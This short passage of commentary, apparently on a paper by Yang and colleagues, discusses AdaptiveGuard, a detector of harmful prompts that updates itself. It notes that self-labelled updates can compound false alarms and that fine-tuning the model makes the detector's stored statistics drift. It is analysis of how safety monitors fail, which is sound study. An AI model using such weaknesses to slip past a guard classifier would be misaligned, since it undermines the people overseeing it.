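Yang and colleagues simulated automatic updating using only harmful prompts that the detector had correctly flagged, so they avoided the hardest part, which is deciding the right label. A bank's detector would also flag some transfer requests written in slang. If the system automatically learned to treat those as unsupported, each false alarm would make the next one more likely, so a person still has to supply the labels.

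AdaptiveGuard also changes the language model, not just a head on top of it. Each update can shift the hidden states, which makes the stored mean and covariance less accurate for later prompts. Retraining only a head on a frozen model avoids this because the hidden states don't change.
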